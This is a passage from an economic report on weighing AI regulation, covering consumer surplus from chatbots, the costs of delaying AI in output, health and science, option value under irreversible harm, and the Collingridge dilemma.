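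Some of the high answers may not be real valuations. Almost the same share of people refused $150 as refused $55. That could be chance, or some respondents may have refused any offer because they disliked the question. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers warned in 2019 that a few extreme answers can influence the mean too much.

The mean may also be too low. About 12 per cent of the March 2026 respondents turned down $500, the highest offer, and the calculation assumes they valued the tools at exactly $500. A self-employed programmer might lose far more than that in a month without AI. Regular users were also much less willing than occasional ones to give up the tools for money, as one would expect if the high answers were mostly sincere. The survey therefore measures the middle of the distribution well, but the total depends on the top, which it measures badly.

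The concentration of the surplus among users matters to a regulator as much as its total. A rule that affects 5 per cent of users could remove a large part of the surplus if they are the heaviest users, but almost none if they are occasional ones.

### Harm to other people

Consumer surplus counts only what users gain, but chatbots may also harm people who never use them. For example, a job applicant may have to compete with hundreds of AI-written letters, and a voter may read invented news. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it is not a full account of welfare. It also leaves out companies' profits, harms to users such as compulsive use, and any effect on scientific discovery.

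The surplus can still measure what users would lose. When a regulator weighs the cost of a restriction against the harm it would prevent, harm to others counts as part of the harm prevented, so subtracting it from the surplus as well would count it twice.

Some harm to non-users is harder to separate from the surplus because people become users to avoid it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, in line with earlier studies. They then asked students to assume that the other participants at their university were also being paid to deactivate, and the averages fell to $39 and $37.

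Finally, the researchers asked students whether they would prefer all participants, including themselves, to be off the platform. On average, users would have paid $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone and $6 for Instagram. By this measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The most common reason they gave for using it anyway was fear of missing out. The students knew that the mass deactivation would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university, but they thought this fairly likely, giving it a 45 per cent chance in the Instagram study. When asked the same questions about map apps, users wanted to keep them even if everyone else lost them too, so general hostility to phones or technology companies cannot explain the answers about TikTok and Instagram.

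Chatbots probably fall somewhere between TikTok and map apps in how much their value to one person depends on other people using them. A person who asks how to fix a tap gets the same help whether or not the neighbours have a chatbot, but a student who uses one to polish essays may do so partly because classmates do. Suppose the student would want $60 to give it up alone, and $40 of that is compensation for falling behind the others. If the whole class lost its chatbots, the student would lose $20. The AI surveys measure what people would want to be paid to give up chatbots while everyone else keeps them, so they overstate what a universal ban would cost users like this student. They are more accurate for a restriction in one country whose workers and students compete with people elsewhere who can still use the tools.

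### Using the figure to weigh a rule

When a regulator weighs a rule, only the surplus that the rule would remove counts as a cost. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots give users a surplus of $100 billion a year and a government is considering three rules. The first would ban chatbots. The second would switch off one feature, whose users account for $20 billion of the surplus and would lose a quarter of that. The third would make developers file safety reports, which users would never notice. The table gives the sums in billions of dollars a year.

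| Rule | Surplus lost | Cost to firms | Total cost | Harm prevented if the hazard is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 | 51 per cent |
| Feature limit | 5 | 1 | 6 | 120 | 5 per cent |
| Safety reports | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 per cent |

The ban needs strong evidence of danger, but the feature limit needs fairly little. Someone who counted the whole $100 billion against the feature limit would think it needed a probability of 84 per cent, and would probably reject it. The safety reports cost almost nothing but prevent little harm in this example, so they need the same 5 per cent as the feature limit. If the paperwork delayed new products or raised subscription prices, the regulator should add users' losses to the cost of the reports.

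Applying the $172 billion total to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would be misleading. The share for the 19 days that the model was unavailable is about $9 billion, and an opponent of the suspension could claim that American consumers lost that much. But the survey question was about losing every chatbot, and Fable 5's users still had Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's competitors.

Regulators who use these figures to calculate the cost of precaution should also avoid subtracting the value of substitutes twice. People asked to imagine a month without chatbots presumably remember that they could use a search engine or ask a colleague, so their answers already allow for substitutes. According to Nguyen, the answers also allow for the subscription fee, because a subscriber who stops using a service stops paying for it.

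Researchers can estimate what a particular rule would take away from consumers by asking about that rule. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used a method that would suit a rule limiting a feature. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price and in whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices, then divided the feature's effect by the dollar's effect to get the feature's value in dollars. For example, if staff review put people off as much as an extra $4 a month did, a plan without it would be worth $4 a month more to them. A rule against a feature that users dislike could therefore increase their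 surplus. The estimates excluded cases where people took neither plan, so they can be used to value a feature but not the assistant as a whole.

The loss from a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. The annual AI estimates are one month's value multiplied by 12, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect that people would want more than 12 times as much to go without AI for a year. The median payment for giving up Facebook for two weeks was 2.7 times the payment for one week. Over several years, the loss could shrink again as people relearned old methods and companies built other tools. A one-month survey cannot show which effect would be stronger, so a regulator planning a multi-year limit should treat 12 times the monthly figure as a rough guide to the first year only.

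## What a delay would cost in output, health and science

If a limit sets AI back by six months, users on any given day have the AI they would otherwise have had six months earlier. They lose the growth in benefits over those six months. The loss therefore depends on how fast the benefits are growing and how much of that growth comes from the models the limit holds back.

### The arithmetic of delay

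The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI gives its users benefits worth $100 billion a year today, and these benefits grow by 50 per cent a year. The table gives the annual benefits in billions of dollars.

| Restriction | Today | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 122 | 150 | 225 |
| Whole path set back six months | 100 | 100 | 122 | 184 |
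| Only new capabilities set back six months | 100 | 111 | 136 | 203 |
| AI switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the limit delays the whole path of benefits, they stand still for six months and then grow as before. From then on they are 18 per cent lower than they would have been, because half a year's growth at 50 per cent a year multiplies benefits by the square root of 1.5, or 1.22, and 1 ÷ 1.22 is 0.82.

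But benefits also grow because more people use AI, prices fall and users get better at using it, and a limit on new models need not stop any of that. The third row assumes that new capabilities supply half of the growth, measured in logarithms. Each half alone would multiply benefits by about 1.22 a year, since 1.22 × 1.22 is about 1.5. The limit then holds back only the half that comes from new capabilities, so the loss falls to about 10 per cent.

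The total dollar loss from a delay keeps growing as long as annual benefits keep rising. If the benefits level off, the delayed path catches up, and the total loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the full rise in annual benefits. For example, if AI's value rose from $100 billion a year to $1,000 billion and stayed there, a six-month delay would cost a total of $450 billion (0.5 years × $900 billion a year).

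If pacing slowed growth from 50 to 25 per cent a year for two years, annual benefits would reach $156 billion instead of $225 billion, a loss of 31 per cent. A complete standstill of about 11 months would cause the same loss.

These sums could be too high, since companies might catch up afterwards if their researchers kept working during the limit, or too low, since some limits would also reduce the benefits people already have. Raghuram Rajan points out in Mint that building fewer data centres would raise the price of using AI, which he thinks would give employers time to adjust.

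Critics of a pause do not always separate existing benefits from new ones. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The economist Gans (2024) objected in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* that a pause "would only delay such benefits" as cancer detection, tutoring and self-driving vehicles. But he also wrote that start-ups had already brought these advances to market, so a pause in training would have left them on sale while delaying any further benefits from stronger models. He did not estimate those further benefits, and he granted that a pause might be advisable.

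### Forecasts of output

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy compare a future with AI to one without it, so they measure what the economy would lose by forgoing AI altogether. The best-known low forecast is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years.

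Acemoglu estimated the rise in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected 5 per cent of tasks, weighted by their value, and made them 13 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65 per cent. He expected GDP to rise more, by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the version published in a journal in 2025, kept the productivity estimate of 0.66 per cent and warned that even this could be too high.

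Other forecasts are far higher. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, cites Goldman Sachs's prediction that AI will add 7 per cent, or $7 trillion, to world output over ten years, and a McKinsey estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year.

If the gains arrived evenly over ten years, a six-month delay would reduce output in each later year by a twentieth of the ten-year gain. That is 0.06 to 0.08 per cent of GDP on Acemoglu's figures and 0.35 per cent, or about $350 billion a year worldwide, on Goldman Sachs's. A delay of two and a half years on Acemoglu's figures would cost roughly as much as six months on Goldman Sachs's, so people who agree about the length of a pause can still disagree greatly about its cost.

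Acemoglu's estimate is based on studies of tools that already existed, so it describes the gains from using those tools in more work. The higher forecasts depend on AI reaching much more of the economy, which probably requires better systems than anyone had built at the time. A limit on new models would therefore put more of the gains in the higher forecasts at risk than of those in Acemoglu's estimate.

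### More code, few more finished products

Programmers adopted AI early, so software offers some of the best evidence on tools newer than those Acemoglu considered. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

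Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that write code on their own, made 180 per cent more code changes. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

The gain shrank because people still had to review and combine the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which means that extra code makes up very poorly for a shortage of reviewers. A simplified version of their model with one stage, in which code and review have equal weight, shows the effect:

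output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also tracked four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones.

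These counts leave out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the gain may have gone. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey. Almost a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. While 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive, only 37 per cent said it had improved their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same share as a year earlier. Both figures are respondents' own judgements. AI could also have produced gains without raising profits, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers.

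*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

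Some of that rise would have happened without AI, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI itself caused a 1.46-fold increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent as automated reviewers took over. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code achieved, and they regard the results from this company, which gave its staff unlimited AI tools, as an upper bound.

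These gains all come from AI that people already use, so a limit on future models would not remove them. An estimate based on the 180 per cent rise in code changes would also exaggerate the loss from a delay, because the rise in releases is much closer to what customers received. But the next model could be worth more than past gains suggest. If human review limits output, a model that could review code reliably would be more valuable than one that only wrote it faster.

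Researchers have not yet established how much of the growth depends on new models, so the 50 per cent share in the invented example is still a guess. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output kept rising as they gained experience with AI, but stronger models came out in the same months. The researchers tried to separate the two effects and checked their method by testing for a release in August 2025, when no model had come out. This imaginary release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. The growth in consumer surplus between March and July 2026 came entirely from new users, which suggests that wider use matters a good deal.

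### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. This four-week loss of one product people already had was closer to switching AI off than to delaying a new model.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian GitHub users who listed an employer or other organisation published about half as many releases for two working days and then recovered. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

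Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries for four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant fall in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests on their projects. Less experienced Italians were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes, which beginners find hard to spot, had been slowing them down.

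Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 per cent, or about a day and a quarter of work each over four weeks. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while longer-standing users showed no significant loss. Overall output returned to normal after the ban, though the newest users may not have recovered fully within four weeks.

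Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week alone, so the longer period does not explain the disagreement. The two teams compared Italy with different countries and defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. A developer who loses a useful tool may still do something every day but get less done over the week.

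Some Italians got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped, and so did use of the anonymous browsing network Tor. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that was still available. Output fell by about 5 per cent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in the others. The difference could be due to chance, so they found no evidence of much switching. The more people found ways round the ban, the more these estimates understate what ChatGPT was worth to them.

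Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 per cent during the ban. Lost output can hardly explain a gap of that size. A firm that made no profit for four weeks would lose about 8 per cent of a year's profit, or roughly half a per cent of its value if investors priced it at 15 times annual profit. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or other news may have hurt the same firms.

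The evidence of an effect on financial analysts is firmer. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later peer-reviewed article by the same researchers, reports that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

Italy banned ChatGPT when it was only four months old. By April 2026 the company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written, so a similar interruption would probably reduce its engineers' output by much more than 6 per cent.

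### Waiting for safer cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of how delaying AI can lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how much safer than human drivers these cars should be before the public could use them. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

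RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* says that introducing autonomous vehicles before they are perfect could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the saving over 15 years in the thousands.

About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If every car had become 10 per cent safer at once, that would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. To save several hundred thousand, self-driving cars would have to keep improving after their release and eventually do much of the driving. Nobody had built such cars by 2017, so the figures are a forecast.

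Driverless taxis have since provided some real-world evidence. Researchers at Waymo compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The company produced that comparison itself, and its taxis operate only in areas it has chosen and mapped. The distance is also too short to learn much about deaths, since American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles and would probably have caused no more than one death over the same distance.

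RAND's argument is about how safe a product must be before the public can use it, and American regulators never demanded near-perfection. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver since 2020, so engineering problems and cost probably explain much of the wait for driverless cars. These cars run largely on specialised systems, so a limit on the most capable general models would do little to delay them.

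### Medicines and discoveries

A short delay to a medicine can do permanent harm. Suppose a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. If it arrives six months late, 50,000 people die who would have lived, even if its use then grows just as it would have without the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated such losses on a far larger scale. The biggest hopes are for cures from AI that nobody has built yet, so estimates of the lives at stake depend on guesses about what that AI could do and how soon.

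A delay in research may not postpone a medicine by the same amount. If a laboratory already has more promising compounds than it can test, getting the next batch six months late may not change when patients receive a drug. The delay would matter more if a better AI model could pick out the compounds that work and shorten the trials.

Rajan reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians still have to check claims like these, and a backlog would mean that a delay in AI held back less progress, as a queue for drug trials would in medicine. If checking takes a year, six months without new manuscripts would have little effect at first.

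The type of limit also affects how far a delay would set back science. Rajan writes that AI companies are giving their unreleased models even greater research abilities. A company allowed to train a model but not sell it could still use it for its own research and publish the results. A limit on training would delay those discoveries too.

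## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Delaying a technology means people go without its benefits in the meantime, but it can also give them time to find out whether the technology is dangerous. If the harm would be permanent, that knowledge can be worth more than the lost benefits, even when going ahead looks worthwhile on average. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives.

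Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should allow development on wild land if it might later learn that the land was worth more untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The usual cost-benefit method replaces each uncertain value with its average and compares the totals. Henry found that a planner who does this will build the road too often, even if the planner is neutral about risk, because the road can be built later but the forest cannot be restored.

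The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses invented figures to illustrate a similar choice. Clearing a forest later is worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. A government that waits to find out can choose the more valuable option in either case, but clearing the forest today removes that choice.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, with a 10 per cent chance that adopting it does permanent harm of 150. The harm would be the same in either period. Adopting now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares this with zero for never adopting, and so favours adoption.

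If a regulator could instead wait one period, learn the truth and allow the technology only if it was safe, the expected benefit would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10, but it also gives a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a harm of 150 while losing another 10 in benefits. That chance is worth 0.1 × (150 − 10) = 14 on average, so the expected net gain from waiting is 4.

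If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the risk in the second period is still 10 per cent, but only 10 of benefits remain. Adopting then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator would refuse and end up with nothing. Adopting now is better because it is worth 5.

| Probability of harm | Adopt now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 12.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
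| 10 per cent | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | −10 | 8 | 0 |

A permanent ban on this technology would forgo 20 to prevent a harm of 150, so it makes sense only if the probability of harm is above about 13 per cent. A one-period delay that reveals whether the harm would occur makes sense if that probability is above about 7 per cent. Option value therefore reduces the evidence needed to justify a temporary restriction, but only if people learn something while it lasts.

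Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* how two measures of option value differ. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure, called quasi-option value, is what learning adds to the value of waiting. In this example it is 9, because waiting is worth 9 with learning and nothing without it. Dixit and Pindyck's measure, from the theory of investment, is how much the chance to wait improves on a choice between now and never. Here it is 9 − 5 = 4. Quoting 9 as the net gain from delay would ignore the 5 that immediate adoption would have brought.

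Few researchers have measured option value outside finance. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered less than questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more first accounted for over three-quarters of what they would pay. Justus Wesseler, who later estimated what India lost by delaying Golden Rice, suggested in 2000 that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value.

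### When learning does not call for more caution

The ring road was an all-or-nothing choice, but regulators often decide how much of an activity to allow. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied this kind of choice for a pollutant that builds up as people consume. They asked whether a society that expects the science to improve should consume less today than one that doesn't.

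The prospect of learning more about a pollutant can justify either more or less precaution now. Society may get bad news and regret having let the pollutant build up, which is a reason to emit less now. But a society that will soon know how much is safe can respond accurately then, so it needs a smaller safety margin now.

Gollier and his co-authors found that caution is sure to win if people's absolute prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is at least twice their absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike the uncertainty itself. In the standard model where relative risk aversion γ is the same at every level of consumption c, the condition is:

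(γ + 1) ÷ c ≥ 2 × γ ÷ c, which means γ ≤ 1

When γ is 1, losing a tenth of one's income hurts rich and poor people equally. Economists often assume a γ of about 2, which means the loss hurts poor people more. The condition then fails, and the prospect of learning may justify less caution today.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the older result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time (a high γ in the standard model). For AI, this exception matters most for harms that grow gradually with use. A regulator who expects good evidence next year might reasonably allow a little more use this year, provided that a sharp cut would still be possible.

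### Slower adoption of a faster technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of waiting to a technology that every sector of the economy can use and that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

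People in the model become more confident as time passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability that one is coming, and assume that it would take 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and to about 3 per cent after 40. A planner should move a sector to the new technology once:

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance that the sector is stuck × value of what it would then lose

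The two technologies begin equally productive, so the extra output starts at zero and grows as the new one pulls ahead. Meanwhile the chance of disaster shrinks. The planner therefore introduces the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do least damage.

In one example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and half the sectors using the new one could not switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the first sector should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the first should adopt it after about 9 years, but the last after almost 60.

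Faster growth in the technology's abilities delays full adoption because the damage grows with those abilities and never ends in a sector that is stuck with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, the present value is 500. The benefits also grow faster, but a planner who waits still gets most of them because they lie far in the future.

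This result depends heavily on its assumptions. It holds only if the damage is at least as large as the technology's whole output in each sector. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure also depends on a growth rate barely below the discount rate, which makes any permanent loss enormous. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that damage would be one to five times output and chose the 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk from AI. They stress that nobody knows the true values.

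In the model, the technology also improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. In practice, customers' spending pays for much of AI's improvement, so slow adoption would probably slow the technology too, and the losses from waiting would be larger than the model implies.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives a firmer reason not to leave the timing to companies. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when firms don't bear the full damage, some rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date would be better than no regulation.

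### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone reveals the danger, no matter how few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. In that case, regulators are more likely to notice a harm when more people use the technology.

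Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a period, does damage of 30 a period if it is harmful, and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. A regulator who could never find out whether it was harmful would refuse it, because it would lose 2 a period on average. Now suppose that one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can then stop using it if it is. The first period still loses 2 on average, but the second has a 60 per cent chance of bringing 10, which is worth 6 on average. Allowing the technology is therefore worth 4 over the two periods, while waiting is worth nothing because the regulator learns only from use.

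The answer changes if people cannot stop. The table compares the best amount of early adoption in Gans's model for a regulator with and without the chance to learn.

| Source of knowledge | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt more | Adopt less if the technology looked worthwhile; perhaps adopt some if it did not |
| Laboratory tests or time | No change | Adopt less if the technology looked worthwhile; no change if it did not |

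The two-period example, where waiting was better than adopting now, belongs in the bottom-right cell. In the cell above it, a partial launch can be best. If the chance of harm in the last example were 30 per cent and adoption were permanent, the regulator would do best by allowing about 58 per cent of full use in the first period. That much use would give a fair chance of noticing the harm, while leaving the rest of the economy free to stay out.

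How much laboratory tests can reveal therefore matters, and Gans thinks it varies by field. Tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in use as in the laboratory. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students might when a chatbot can write their essays. Hackers also look for ways round a model's safeguards, as the US government believed someone had done with Claude Fable 5.

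Learning by doing works only if people can detect the harm quickly and survive it. Doctors prescribed DES for decades before they learned of its cancer risk. Gans concentrates on survivable harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

Gans's model has a single regulator, but countries can learn from each other. American patients avoided the harm from practolol because British patients had taken it first. Gans points out that the chance to learn from others gives each country too little reason to learn for itself. If every country waited for another to go first, none of them would learn anything from use.

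### Stop, wait or go

Regulators seldom learn the truth for certain. They usually get evidence that could mislead them, and have to decide how much of it to require. In 2025 the economist Kim Kaivanto approached this problem with signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy signal is strong enough to act on. The decision depends on a ratio:

(chance of no harm × cost of wrongly restricting) ÷ (chance of harm × cost of wrongly allowing)

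A regulator should restrict a technology if the ratio between the probability of seeing the evidence if the technology is harmful and the probability of seeing it if the technology is harmless exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the chance of harm before seeing the evidence and on how bad each mistake would be. If that chance is 10 per cent and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 9, so the regulator needs fairly strong evidence of harm. If wrongly allowing the technology would be 18 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the regulator should restrict the technology even if the evidence is mildly reassuring.

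Kaivanto divides the possible values of the ratio into three zones. When the ratio is extremely low, the regulator should stop the activity without waiting for more evidence, because no evidence it is likely to see would justify permission. When the ratio is extremely high, the activity should go ahead, because no likely evidence would justify a restriction. In between, the evidence can change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

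The width of the middle zone depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones on a safety test, though scores vary within each group. The table shows what a regulator following Kaivanto's rule would do with a good test, where the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and with a poor one, where they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

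| Ratio | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Restricts 88 per cent of harmful and 58 per cent of harmless technologies | Restricts practically everything |
| 2 | Restricts 42 per cent of harmful and 12 per cent of harmless technologies | Restricts practically nothing |

With a poor test, people who disagree only modestly about costs end up at opposite extremes. Kaivanto expects the same split when the public stops trusting scientists, because evidence people disbelieve cannot affect their decision. Better tests would bring the two sides closer even if they still disagreed about costs.

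He also insists that regulators cannot calculate the ratio until they have specified the restriction, since each restriction has its own costs. For a particular product they can often do this in a regulatory sandbox, a short supervised trial with few users, which also limits the damage if the product is harmful. Kaivanto argues that this approach fails for general-purpose models because nobody can list all their uses, including the mistakes of careless users, the plans of malicious ones, and whatever people can do by combining several AI tools. Regulators therefore cannot credibly estimate the costs or the ratio.

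This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have calculated the right policy for AI as a whole. It is a weaker reason for doing nothing, because a government that declines to choose has in effect allowed the technology. Rough limits on the ratio may also be enough if all its plausible values fall in the same zone. The loss from wrongly delaying new models by six months is far easier to estimate than the loss from wrongly restricting AI. The loss from wrongly allowing new models is harder to estimate, because estimates of the possible harm run from very little to human extinction.

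### How much waiting teaches and what people can undo

The two-period example assumed that waiting one period reveals everything. Suppose instead that waiting exposes a real hazard only some of the time and never raises a false alarm. With the original 10 per cent chance of harm, waiting is better than adopting now only if it exposes at least 71 per cent of real hazards. If it exposes 50 per cent, waiting is worth 2 and adopting now is worth 5.

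The case for adopting now is also stronger if the harm can be undone. Suppose people adopt the technology immediately, learn by the end of the first period whether it is harmful, and can then stop and repair part of the damage. If they could repair more than a third of it, adopting now would be better than waiting.

Lost benefits can be permanent too. If the first period's benefit were worth more than 14 instead of 10, adopting now would be better than waiting. Patients who would die before a delayed treatment arrived are in this position. If the delay only postponed the benefits, so that people still received the full 20 once they knew the technology was safe, waiting would be worth 18. A mathematical proof, for example, loses little of its value if it appears a year late.

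These conditions make the purpose of an AI delay as important as its length. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more beneficial. Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on researchers spending that time on safety. What they could learn also depends on which activities the limit stops. OpenAI found the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model after training it, so a ban on training would have prevented the discovery. A pause in training could still give researchers time to build better tests, but they would have to try them on weaker models.

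Whether people can undo a release depends partly on how the developer distributes the model and how people use it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harmed students. Any reversal becomes harder as people come to depend on a technology.

Gans has therefore urged governments to change institutions and infrastructure so that AI adoption is easier to reverse. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build their capacity to act before the risks and benefits are unmistakable, because once they are, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Such preparations cost money, but they forgo few of AI's benefits and could shorten any restriction that later became necessary.

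## Control and growing dependence: the Collingridge dilemma

The more people depend on a technology, the more it costs to restrict, so the cost of precaution can rise while a government is still deciding what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

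One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how companies designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the dependence on oil. Decades later the effects were obvious, but changing course was hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes the difficulty to growing interdependence. Other technologies had developed around the car, so changing the car meant changing them too.

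Leaded petrol, which Collingridge also had in mind, fits the dilemma only partly. Officials had Clark's warning before any motorist depended on the fuel, so a lack of warning doesn't explain why they failed to act while it was easy.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

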